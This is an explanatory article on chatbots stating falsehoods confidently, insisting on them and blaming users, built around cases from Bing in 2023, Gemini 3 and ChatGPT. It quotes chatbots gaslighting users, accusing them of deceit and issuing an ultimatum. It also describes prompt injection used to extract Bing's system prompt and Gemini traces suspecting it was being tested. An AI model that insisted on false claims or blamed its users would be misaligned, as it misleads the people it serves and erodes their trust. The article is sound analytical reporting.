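# Confident false claims, manipulation and gaslighting by chatbots

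## How a chatbot comes to state a fact

In February 2023 a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where a film was showing. The chatbot answered that the film had not come out yet and, a few messages later, that the year was 2022. When the user said that a phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone had a virus or the wrong settings. It ended by offering a button with the words "I admit that I was wrong". The programmer Simon Willison reported the exchange in *Bing* (2023).

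Bing's chatbot ran on a large language model, and so do ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how probable each possible next token is. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Everything a chatbot states, true or false, comes from repeating this calculation many times. The program does not check the finished sentence against the world unless someone has added a step that does so. The question "Is this film showing today?" is a useful example because a correct answer depends on facts about both the film and the day.

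### Training

The calculation depends on billions of numbers, called the model's weights. Developers first set them in pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token in a very large collection of text and the training program adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a base model that has learned the distribution of language in the collection. The model also learns facts in this process, because information about who directed a film improves its predictions of sentences about that film.

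A model's training text ends at its knowledge cutoff. If a film opened after that date, the text has casting news, a trailer and a future release date, but no reviews or showtimes. "It has not come out yet" fits this text very well, and was true when people wrote the text.

Chatbots are often used years after their models' training cutoffs. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a test of whether models can tell which facts they have learned, gives reported cutoffs of September 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and October 2023 for its GPT-4o. When the paper appeared in November 2026, GPT-5 was about two years behind and GPT-4o about three. Developers could keep training a finished model on newer text, but *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for locating cutoffs, notes that this can be impractical for very large models and that new data can damage what the model learned before, so major updates are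 rare.

The cutoff is also less exact than a single date suggests. *LLMLagBench* found several partial cutoffs within one model, possibly one for each stage of training. Willison noticed in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025) that Anthropic had published two dates for its Claude 4 models. It gave March 2025 for the training data and the end of January 2025 for "reliable" knowledge. He guessed that the earlier date keeps the model from answering confidently about months that the data only partly cover. He is probably right, since people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the data will contain relatively little about the last weeks before any cutoff.

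A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model on example answers, few of which will be about films that opened last month. They then have people or other programs score its replies, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. When people do the scoring, engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Willison explains that trainers held vast numbers of conversations with ChatGPT and picked the best responses. This stage produces the habits a user notices, such as answering the question directly, keeping a certain tone, and hedging or declining in some cases and not in others.

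### Where today's date comes from

The weights are a file of numbers that stays the same after release, so the same input yields the same probabilities three years later. The model has no clock. Besides the weights, it has only its context, which is all the text it can read while answering: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any search results. If today's date isn't in that text, the model can only produce the year its training made most probable. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) that developers instil this year in post-training and can easily override it with a line of instructions.

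Operators usually supply such a line in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and that most users never see. According to Willison, the current date is near the top of this prompt for almost every model from every provider. In Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published prompt for one of the company's models, the date is a placeholder that the software fills in when a conversation starts. The same passage gives the model's reliable cutoff as the end of May 2026 and says the model should answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from today. For later events, the model should admit that it often cannot know, give its latest information with a warning, and point to web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after the cutoff that it cannot check.

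Anthropic's *System prompts*, the page that introduces these texts, says they do not apply when a developer uses the model through the company's programming interface. If the developer doesn't supply a date there, the model isn't told one. Anthropic has since added that the published prompts are the ones for some chats with web search switched off. It does not publish the versions for chats with search.

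Text in the context can also counteract what a model learned in training. In April 2026 Willison pointed to a sentence in the prompt for Claude 4.6 stating that Donald Trump was the current US president. Without it, he wrote, the model would deny this because of its cutoff and everything it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won in 2020. The cutoff cannot explain much, because Anthropic lists August 2025 as the end of the training data for Claude Opus 4.6, and the inauguration took place that January. If Willison is right about the behaviour, years of older text must have outweighed a few months of newer text. In the prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic similarly describes its own suspension of two models in June 2026, after the cutoff, and instructs the model not to deny it.

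### Search, reasoning and the answer

Many chatbots can also search the web. The model writes a query in a set format, the surrounding software runs it and pastes the results into the context, and the model continues writing from there. Searching doesn't change the model's weights, but it gives the model better text to continue if a search is run and the results are current.

Whether a chatbot searches the web depends on its instructions and on the model's own output. The leaked instructions for Bing's chatbot, which Willison reprinted, called for a search whenever a user wanted information. Willison reports that Anthropic's instructions for Claude 4 called for searching more sparingly. Claude was to search immediately for time-sensitive topics, rely on its own knowledge for stable ones, and in doubtful cases answer first and offer to search. "Is this film showing today?" plainly calls for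 a search, but "Who directed it?" does not look time-sensitive, even though the weights may contain nothing about a film released after the cutoff. Amanda Caswell, who tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* in September 2026, found that the chatbots still gave outdated answers despite having access to the web.

Some models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and the product may show the user a summary of it. For the film question, a useful trace would include the date from the system prompt, a comparison with the cutoff and the conclusion that a search is needed. Claude 4 could switch between reasoning and searching within a single reply. The model generates the trace token by token, just as it generates the answer, so the trace can contain the same errors.

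The model then writes its reply one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the context, and the calculation repeats with the longer text. Once "No, the film" is in the context, the next tokens have to fit it. Kalai and colleagues give little weight to this process as a cause of false statements. They point out that people also produce one word at a time, and their statistical argument for why models err applies to any model fitted to the distribution of language, whatever order it writes in.

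### Hallucination and abstention

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. His birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July (or 7 March, since it wrote "03-07"), 15 June and 1 January.

Another definition of a hallucination is a statement without grounding in the training data or the prompt. Under that definition, the false statement that the film "has not come out yet" is not a hallucination, because the training data fully support it. The discussion below uses the broader definition, which counts any plausible falsehood, including outdated facts.

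Instead of guessing, a chatbot can abstain, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Making a model abstain is easy, but making it do so only when appropriate is hard, since a model that always answers "I don't know" never errs but is useless. A good reply to the film question might abstain in part, by giving the announced release date, adding that the information may be old, and suggesting that the user check the cinema's listings.

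### Three things called confidence

People who call a chatbot confident may have any of three quantities in mind, and these can come apart.

**Token probability** is the probability that the model gives its answer. For a question with a fixed set of possible answers, the calculation is short. The model produces a raw score $z$ for each option, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

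$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If "Yes" scores 1 and "No" scores 3, then "No" gets a probability of $e^3/(e^1+e^3)$, about 88%. Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because "it isn't out yet" and "the film is still unreleased" are different strings with the same meaning. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) samples five answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the probability is spread across the groups. A wide spread counts as low confidence.

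**Stated confidence** is the number or phrase the model gives when someone asks how sure it is. Zhang and colleagues had models rate their own answers from 0 to 10.

**Assertiveness** is how certain the wording sounds. The scoring instructions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) use a scale from 0 for hesitant or non-committal language to 1 for language that "leaves no room for doubt", and they rank "almost certain" above "very good chance". Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) that this is the main form of certainty users see, because token probabilities are hidden from them.

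DeepSeek-V3 stated each birthday without a hedge, even though it probably gave none of them a high probability. Its three attempts produced three different dates, which suggests that it spread its probability over many days of the year. With an outdated fact, a model may give "not out yet" a high probability every time, because the old text is consistent. A warning system based on token probabilities might therefore catch the invented birthday but miss the error about the film.

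Zhang and colleagues found that token probability and stated confidence were only weakly related across 30 models and eight multiple-choice tasks. The question-by-question correlation between the two measures averaged 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that each measure improved predictions of when a model would abstain, even after accounting for the other. Stated confidence was the worse predictor of whether the answer was right.

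### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about films. It claims 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 42 right, which is 70%. On the other 40 it claims 60% and gets 24 right, exactly 60%. The second group shows perfect calibration and the first is overconfident by 20 points. To get one number, researchers average the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

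$$0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.12$$

In Zhang and colleagues' data, stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.191 in base models and 0.287 in models after post-training. This suggests that post-training may make calibration worse, but the comparison probably does not isolate its effect, because the researchers gave the base models two worked examples to imitate and gave the others only instructions about format.

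Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. A model that gets 70% of all questions right could attach "70%" to every answer and have a calibration error of zero, but this wouldn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so no single conversation can establish it.

### Four steps

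What happened in the Bing conversation divides into four steps.

1. The claim is false: the film has not come out, or the year is 2022.
2. The chatbot states it confidently, in its wording or with an explicit assurance.
3. The chatbot keeps to the claim after the user has offered evidence against it. This is insistence.
4. The chatbot blames the user, or the user's phone, for the disagreement.

A chatbot can make a false claim without stating it confidently, as in "I don't think it's out yet, but my information may be old." It can also state a false claim confidently without insisting on it. DeepSeek-V3 gave false birthdays without hedging, but nobody objected, so it had no occasion to insist. A chatbot may repeat a wrong date five times and stay polite about the user throughout. A chatbot can also insist on something true, because users make mistakes too. Willison records that Anthropic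 asked Claude 4 to think a correction through before accepting it for that reason.

Whether a chatbot that goes through these steps is lying to the user or gaslighting them depends partly on how those terms are defined and partly on the evidence, which differs for each step. Mathematical work on guessing covers false claims and their missing hedges, but not blaming the user. Calibration tests measure how confidently a chatbot states its claims across many answers. To measure insistence, researchers have to contradict the chatbot and see how it responds. Blame is easiest to find in records of real conversations, but these rarely include a count of the conversations in which the chatbot didn't blame the user.

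## The 2023 conversation in which Bing insisted the year was 2022

Microsoft released its new Bing on 7 February 2023 and gave access to people from a waiting list. According to Know Your Meme, a Reddit user posted the conversation about the film on 12 February. Jon Uleis summarised it in a tweet the next day, and news outlets were covering it by 14 February. Willison quotes the longest excerpt, though he gives only highlights.

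### From a film listing to an ultimatum

The user first asked where "avatar" was showing that day. The chatbot took this to mean the 2009 film, so the user named the sequel, *Avatar: The Way of Water*. The chatbot replied that the sequel was not showing yet because it would be released on 16 December 2022. The film had already been out for about two months. This reply begins the first of the four steps, the false claim, and also the second, because it contains no hedge.

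The user then asked for the date, and the chatbot correctly gave it as 12 February 2023. The conversation now contained enough information to spot the mistake, but the chatbot compared the two dates and got their order wrong. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*, quotes a line that is missing from Willison's highlights: "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022." The same reply said the release was "in the future". The user's next message in Willison's version refers back to those words, so the line almost certainly belongs here.

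The user objected that 2022 cannot be in the future if the year is 2023. The chatbot agreed, apologised for an error in its previous response, and said that it had meant 12 February 2022. It told the user to wait about ten months for the film. The third step, insistence, begins here for the claim about the film, because the chatbot repeated the claim after the user had given a sound argument against it. The same reply introduced a second false claim, that the year was 2022.

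When the user answered that it was 2023, the chatbot suggested checking the date on a device. It also said that the user might be "confused or mistaken" and added, "Please trust me, I'm Bing, and I know the date." This was a mild form of the fourth step, blame, and it came when the user had only stated the year and had not yet offered evidence. The user then reported that a phone showed 2023. The chatbot had recommended this check itself, but it now proposed that the phone had the wrong settings, a bug or a virus. Insistence on the year, in the strict sense, began only with this reply, one reply after the first hint of blame. The four steps help sort what happened, but a chatbot need not take them in order.

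The user then argued that the chatbot was wrong because it was new. It replied that it had been around since 2009, but that was the year the Bing search engine launched. Microsoft had released the chatbot five days before this conversation. The chatbot called itself "very confident" and said it had access to the web, the news, the calendar and the time. It offered to show evidence that the year was 2022, but it never produces any in the highlights.

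From then on the replies were mostly about the user, whom the chatbot accused of wasting its time and of being "unreasonable and stubborn". The user then offered it reasons to believe that the year was 2022, probably meaning to type 2023. The chatbot refused to listen, even though 2022 was its own position. By this stage its replies seem to have followed the pattern of a quarrel more than any question about the date.

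The user insisted they had good intentions, and the chatbot accused them of deceit. When the user asked how they could help it believe them, it listed three options: admit the error and apologise, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". It said it would end the conversation itself if the user chose none of them.

### Why the cutoff is not enough

An old training cutoff is the obvious explanation, and there is some evidence for one. Several people had got the chatbot to print what appeared to be its system prompt through prompt injection, which means writing a message to override the operator's instructions. Know Your Meme credits Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, with an early success on 9 February. Marvin von Hagen got a similar text by claiming to be a developer at OpenAI, the company that supplied the model. The text calls the chatbot Sydney, Microsoft's internal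 codename, and gives the end of its internal knowledge as "some point in the year of 2021".

Willison considered whether the chatbot had made up the document, but other people had extracted effectively the same text by different methods. That is decent evidence that the wording came from Microsoft, though it doesn't prove that the text was complete or that every line was in force during the conversation about the film.

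A cutoff in 2021 would account for the first false claim. The rest of the conversation is harder to fit.

The leaked instructions called for a search on a question like this one and allowed up to three searches per reply. The chatbot was supposed to base its factual statements on the results, and to add no facts of its own if the results were insufficient. If it had followed these rules and found a current cinema listing, it would have answered correctly. The quoted highlights do not show whether it ran no search or found an old page about a forthcoming film, though either may have happened.

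The chatbot had also given the right date. The leaked text, as Willison reprints it, contains no line with the current date, so the date must have come from elsewhere in the context. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) also noted that the bot gave the correct date when asked directly. It wrongly took the mistake about the film as a sign that Bing ran on GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later described the system as "Sydney with GPT-4" in a Wired interview carried on the news pages of HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team.

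The chatbot most likely changed the date to keep its claim about the film consistent. Three details suggest this. It dropped the correct year only after the user pointed out the contradiction. It changed only the year, keeping the day and month, which was the smallest change that would put the release in the future. In the same sentence, it noted that the new date fell before 16 December 2022, as its claim required.

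This is an inference from the text, and nobody has published the probabilities, search results or full context that could confirm it. A 2022 date in a search result or an example conversation might also have misled the model, though it is less clear why it would then still give the day as 12 February. The current year a model states can also differ from the one implied by its choice of tense, and the two may have differed here.

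The need for consistency also doesn't explain why the chatbot dropped the correct date rather than its claim that the film wasn't out yet, since dropping either one would have removed the contradiction. The training cutoff may matter here after all, because text from 2021 and earlier would all have supported the claim about the film, while only a line or two of context supported the correct date. It would take experiments, rather than one conversation, to establish how strongly models tend to stay consistent with their own earlier answers.

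### Microsoft's explanation

Pringle showed the replies to Microsoft before her article appeared. A spokesperson answered that the product was a preview, that the company expected mistakes, and that feedback would help improve the models. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into responses outside its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested this happened because a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the tone of the messages it received. It added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would never see it.

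The first cause, length, fits this conversation badly. Willison quotes or describes 12 messages from the user. The reply that Pringle adds may have answered a thirteenth, and there may have been others, so the exchange could have reached 15 questions by the end. But unless the highlights leave out a great deal, the false claim about the film came in reply to the second message, the claim that the year was 2022 in reply to the fourth or fifth, and the claim about a virus in reply to the sixth or seventh. If length had any effect, it can only have made the last part worse.

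Willison records another exchange, in which a Twitter user gave Bing a link to Willison's article and mentioned that, according to the article, Bing had thought it was 2022. Bing ran a search and answered that the article was untrue and that Willison had made up the conversation. As Willison quotes the exchange, Bing gave this answer after a single message from the user.

The second cause, mirroring, explains the exchange better than the first. When the user wrote "you are wrong trust me on this one", the chatbot clearly reused the wording: its reply contained "Trust me on this one" and called the user "the one who is wrong". But the user had been blunt at most, and had not accused the chatbot of stubbornness, rudeness or bad intentions. Mirroring may therefore explain why the chatbot contradicted the user so flatly, but it is not enough to explain the insults.

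Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, offered a related explanation on Twitter that month. He wrote that Microsoft had initially missed one kind of attack, in which people sent rude or strange messages over several turns until the model lost track of who had said what and began to predict the user's next message instead of replying. Willison (2023) reprinted the remark in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*. Parts of the conversation do read as if the speakers had changed places, since one would expect Bing's line "You are not listening to me" to come from the user. But Bing also said "I have been a good Bing", which plainly isn't a user's line, so the confusion was partial at most. This user also didn't send anything very rude or strange.

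None of these accounts deals with the year. Microsoft did admit in its post that Bing struggled with questions that need very timely data, such as live sports scores, and cinema times are presumably a similar problem. It also said it planned to send the model four times as much search material for factual questions, such as those about financial reports. More search material would help with Bing's first answer, but it would help much less when a chatbot has the right date and then abandons it.

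Around 17 February, Microsoft announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that it was limiting users to 5 chat turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

With this cap, the conversation about the film would have ended around when the chatbot called the user confused. The user would have missed the virus and the ultimatum but still seen the false release claim and the false year. So the cap mainly limited the blame, not the false claims or their confident wording. Microsoft soon relaxed it. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a rise to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* later reports 120 per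 day.

### Willison's conjecture

ChatGPT, public since the end of November 2022, had produced nothing like this range of strange replies. In an essay in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, wrote that the contrast puzzled him because he had assumed Bing and ChatGPT were closely related.

Willison thought the leaked instructions might explain Bing's behaviour. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human feedback, and he had assumed that Microsoft did the same with Bing. But the long list of rules made him think Microsoft might instead have taken a newer OpenAI model and described the desired behaviour in a prompt. He pointed to the line asking for responses that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and joked that Bing was managing that. He called himself an "enthusiastic amateur" on these questions.

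The document offers some further support. The reprinted version has rules on advertisements, song lyrics and jokes, but none on what to do when a user says an answer is wrong. It requires the chatbot to avoid vague responses, which may have discouraged hedging, and to identify as "Bing Search", which would explain the chatbot's claim to have existed since 2009.

*I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* (Willison, 2023), a short post from 19 February, links to a similar theory from the writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen suspected that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model that had not been through OpenAI's training on human feedback, and had rushed it out to get ahead of Google.

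The evidence for the conjecture's two claims is uneven. One claim is that the prompt shaped the chatbot's behaviour, which Parakhin largely confirmed when he announced "Prompt v96", wrote that his team had "iterated on prompts a lot", and said the new version would change the tone of voice. Willison reasonably took this as support for his hunch. Parakhin also conceded that the chatbot "shouldn't sound so confident" when filling gaps in its knowledge.

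The other claim, that Microsoft released the model without training on human feedback, remains unproven. At the launch Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for the model, said that the company was working with OpenAI to improve the model's behaviour through fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model. Her remark rules out a model steered by its prompt alone, but fine-tuning can consist entirely of imitating example conversations, without any human feedback. At the start of March Parakhin wrote that the chatbot's new modes differed in their prompts, fine-tuning and training on human feedback. Microsoft therefore seems to have been using human feedback by then, but his remark doesn't establish whether it was doing so on 12 February.

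A later Wall Street Journal report gives some support to Willison's view. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, the Journal found that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early in 2023 against integrating GPT-4 into Bing without further training. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* gives the same account, but both articles rely on the Journal, so they count as one piece of evidence. If the Journal is right, OpenAI thought the model needed more training than it got. That would not show that the missing training was on human feedback, or that such training would have made the chatbot accept a correction about the year.

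Nadella gave a different account in Wired. He said Microsoft had not launched the system the day he first saw it, because building a "safety harness" took a lot of work.

### A complaint from November 2022

At least one user had warned of such behavior. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed to a Microsoft support forum thread from 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, in which a user in India complained about a rude new chat mode in Bing. The chatbot had called the user "either ignorant or stubborn" and refused to accept feedback. Elsewhere in the thread, it wrote about its creator's secret mission against someone named Sophia. The forum has since gone offline, but an archived copy remains.

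Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago* traces the discovery to Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, and reports that Microsoft had tested the chatbot in India and Indonesia before the launch. It is unclear whether anyone responsible for Bing read the complaint. Willison guessed that they hadn't, because the thread was too odd for anyone to escalate. In April 2023, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it had used "state-of-the-art methods" to identify and reduce harms before release. If so, those methods either missed this behaviour or did not remove it.

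The thread makes it harder to attribute the hostility to the publicity in February, when many people were trying to provoke the chatbot and its searches could turn up articles about its own outbursts. The quoted passages show the chatbot casting blame and refusing correction nearly three months earlier. However, they contain no false date, and the version tested in November may have run on a different model.

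### What the screenshots can establish

Willison first thought the conversation looked like a prank. He decided it probably wasn't, because it matched other strange exchanges appearing at the time, the poster's comment history looked like an ordinary Reddit user's, and Ben Thompson, a technology analyst he trusted, had described the same patterns in his own sessions with Bing. In Digital Trends' *'I want to be human.'*, a reporter similarly called the chatbot "relentlessly argumentative" after a first session with it.

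Microsoft's response is probably better evidence than any of these. If the screenshots were fake, the company had good reason to say so, and its server records might well have shown it. Instead, in the statement that Pringle quotes, the spokesperson talked about mistakes in a preview. A day or so later, Microsoft acknowledged in general terms that the chatbot's tone could go wrong. Neither statement confirms that this conversation is genuine, but together with the other reports they make a forgery unlikely.

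It is unclear whether Bing gave the false year in more than one conversation. The Independent reported that Bing had insisted to "some users" that it was 2022, but the plural may just reflect how often people shared the one conversation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 511* lists four reports under the date of 12 February. These are Uleis's tweet and three news articles, so they need not represent four separate conversations. The entry also describes the question as one about films released in 2023, although *The Way of Water* came out in December 2022.

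If the screenshots are genuine, they show that a chatbot in public use could go through all four steps in one conversation, with a user who was not obviously trying to provoke it. They can't show how often this happened. Microsoft reported that 71% of the ratings on its AI-powered answers were positive, but that figure covers every kind of question and doesn't measure how the chatbot responded when users corrected it.

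The screenshots also don't show why Bing insisted the year was 2022, since they leave out the full system prompt, the search results and the probabilities of alternative outputs. The obvious experiment would have been to ask the same system the same questions a few hundred times, with and without a date in the prompt. But Microsoft capped the sessions within about a week and later changed the prompt and the models, so outsiders never had a stable version to test.

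## Later cases and audits of deployed chatbots, 2025 to 2026

Some later cases are easier to interpret than Bing's because the people involved repeated their question or noted whether search was on. Several organisations have also asked many chatbots fixed sets of questions and graded the answers, which gives error rates that can't be measured from a single conversation.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

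Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, had access to Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025. When he told the model that the year was 2025, it rejected the claim. Karpathy described the exchange on X, and BusinessGhana (2025) published a press report of it.

Karpathy offered news articles, images and Google search results as proof. Gemini replied that he was trying to trick it and that the material was AI-generated, and cited small details in the images as "dead giveaways". The exchange had all four steps, from the false claim to blaming the user. Gemini dismissed more evidence than Bing, which had only a phone's date to explain away.

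Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he did, Gemini looked up the headlines he had mentioned, found that they were real, conceded that its "internal clock was wrong" and apologised for "gaslighting" him. A model's description of its own behaviour is weak evidence about that behaviour, so the apology doesn't settle whether "gaslighting" is the right word.

It is odd that search made such a difference, because Karpathy's documents and the pages from the search tool contained much the same news, and both reached the model as text in its context. The main difference was who supplied them. Developers have good reason to train models to give less weight to material that users paste in, because people use it for prompt injection. Such training may have made Gemini more likely to accept the tool's pages than the user's documents, but this is a guess that one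 conversation can't confirm.

Karpathy also thought Google had given him an early version with an out-of-date system prompt. If so, the prompt may have supported the wrong year, and the public version might have behaved better.

### Real news treated as fiction

Gemini 3's output could still express doubt about the date when the prompt gave it correctly, but mainly in the reasoning traces, which Google shows to users in summary. In November 2025 Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked the model to edit her work. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In the trace, Gemini placed this date in the future and decided to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". It also questioned whether GPT-5 was real, although OpenAI had released it that August. Gemini's reply contained the edits she had asked for and no sign that it had taken her reporting for fiction.

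Another user published similar traces in February 2026, with search turned on. When asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its trace it had called the search results suspicious because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, which it took as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". When asked for the most surprising events of 2026, it considered in its trace whether the system clock was wrong, whether the user wanted predictions, and whether it was in a "specific testing mode". The user said Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. So, unlike in Karpathy's case, search results did not always convince the model, even when its final answer relied on them.

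Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini on so many evaluations that it came to expect them everywhere. She reported that Gemini often gave a probability of 99% or more that it was in a simulated environment. Even during a casual coding task, it estimated a 10% to 65% chance that it was being evaluated.

The traces may also result simply from the prompts having dates after the model's training cutoff. A model's training text contains few documents with such dates, and those few are mostly forecasts, fiction or made-up examples. A prompt dated 2026 therefore resembles fiction or an exercise more than anything else the model has learned from. One of the February traces fits this explanation well, since in it the model cited the prompt's date as further evidence of a test.

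The coding task supports Blair's reading, because it contained no news that the model could treat as false. But she had asked for the probability of an evaluation, and that question alone might have prompted the idea of a test. The February user's account counts against a simple date effect, because that user worked with models from several companies and described the problem as Gemini's, although every model has a cutoff. Both readings may be partly right. A late date could make the context look strange, and training on evaluations could make "this is a test" the preferred explanation. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving Gemini the same tasks with dates before and after its cutoff and counting how often the traces mention a test. They would have to rely on Google's summaries, which do not reproduce the traces word for word.

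### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured the president of Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." It attributed the "confusion" to sensational headlines, misinformation on social media and people mistaking sanctions or criminal charges for military action. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, replied that credible reporting did not support the premise of the question, and that any such claims Barrett was seeing probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

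*Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* (Marcus, 2026) reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. Barrett had asked Marcus to explain the errors, and he answered that pure language models are inevitably stuck in the past. This explains the content of the two false answers, but not why the other two chatbots avoided the mistake, since all four ran on models trained before the raid.

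*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), published in Columbia Journalism Review by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, offers a better explanation. The center's researchers asked ChatGPT Barrett's question again on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The researchers concluded that the system had been inconsistent about when to search.

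Searching costs money and slows the reply, so the companies do not run a search for every message. An automated router decides whether to search based on the question's wording and context. The companies don't disclose how their routers work, and the Tow Center's researchers think the methods change constantly. A router can mistake a question about current events for one that the model's training already covers. Barrett's question may have been especially prone to this error. To a model whose knowledge ended in September 2024, the invasion would look like a false premise rather than news, and correcting a false premise does not seem to require a search.

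Perplexity gave a different reason. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted fewer resources to it, which could lead to an answer from old data.

Marcus found ChatGPT's answer corrected within a couple of hours and took this as a sign that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. He may be right, but a router that only sometimes searches would also explain the change.

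Perplexity denied Maduro's capture without qualification. It added "as of late 2025" only to its claim that he was president, so Columbia Journalism Review is too generous when it calls the answer technically accurate because of that phrase. The article is more convincing when it warns that the tone of such answers risks persuading users that someone has manipulated them.

Barrett's test did not establish whether either chatbot would insist on its claim if a user objected, since the published answers were replies to a question. The blame came in the same reply as the false claim, whereas Bing's had come only after the user disagreed.

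Two users later had long arguments with ChatGPT on similar subjects. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, an April 2026 post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces an exchange about the capture of Maduro. The blogger named CNN, Al Jazeera, the Congressional Research Service and other sources that had reported the capture. ChatGPT answered that the list did not match reality, and suggested that a search tool had invented it or that someone had vandalised Wikipedia. ChatGPT had already said that it should express more uncertainty about recent events, but it kept denying that the capture had happened.

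ChatGPT mainly argued that the capture of a head of state would dominate every front page, and that it could find no record of this. The lack of a record would be good evidence only if ChatGPT had seen the recent news, and a model that hasn't searched has seen none from after its cutoff. Because the event was so big, ChatGPT should have searched for it instead of disbelieving it.

The same blog reprints an account by Abe Gurko, who was using ChatGPT to edit an article that mentioned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. ChatGPT told him that the mayor was Eric Adams. When Gurko objected, it said that he was confused and should check his sources, but it eventually accepted the correction. Gurko then showed it his finished article about the exchange, and it again told him that Mamdani was not the mayor. If he did this in a new conversation, the repeated error is unsurprising, because the earlier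 correction would not have changed the model's weights.

Neither writer mentions the model version or whether search was available. Their accounts are still better evidence of chatbot insistence than Barrett's test, because both writers kept objecting.

### Errors about next year and the word "seventeen"

Some of the errors had little to do with missing information. In January 2026 Futurism (2026) asked several products whether 2027 was next year. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, correctly gave the current year as 2026 but put 2027 two years away and gave next year as 2028. It listed several sources for this. Posts on Reddit suggested that the summary had been giving the wrong answer for more than a week.

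ChatGPT, running the free version of GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began by saying no, but both corrected themselves in the same reply. Claude gave the date as 15 January 2026 and concluded that next year would be 2027. Gemini 3 answered correctly from the start.

Training text from 2025 may explain the "No", since 2027 was not the next year then. After making the false claim, ChatGPT and Claude kept the correct date and dropped the claim, whereas Bing had dropped the date and kept its claim about the film. Evidently, the start of a model's answer doesn't fully determine the rest. It may also have helped that no user was arguing with them.

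In September 2026 a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video of the exchange. ChatGPT said three; the correct answer is four. It spelled the word out letter by letter and still counted three. Husk objected repeatedly and pointed out that ChatGPT had just spelled out four. At one point ChatGPT said "Alright", but when he asked whether it now agreed, it answered, "No, it's still three."

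Language models handle text as tokens rather than letters, which is the usual explanation for miscounts like this. It explains the first answer better than the later ones, which came after the letters had appeared one at a time in the conversation. Correcting the count would not have required a search or newer training data.

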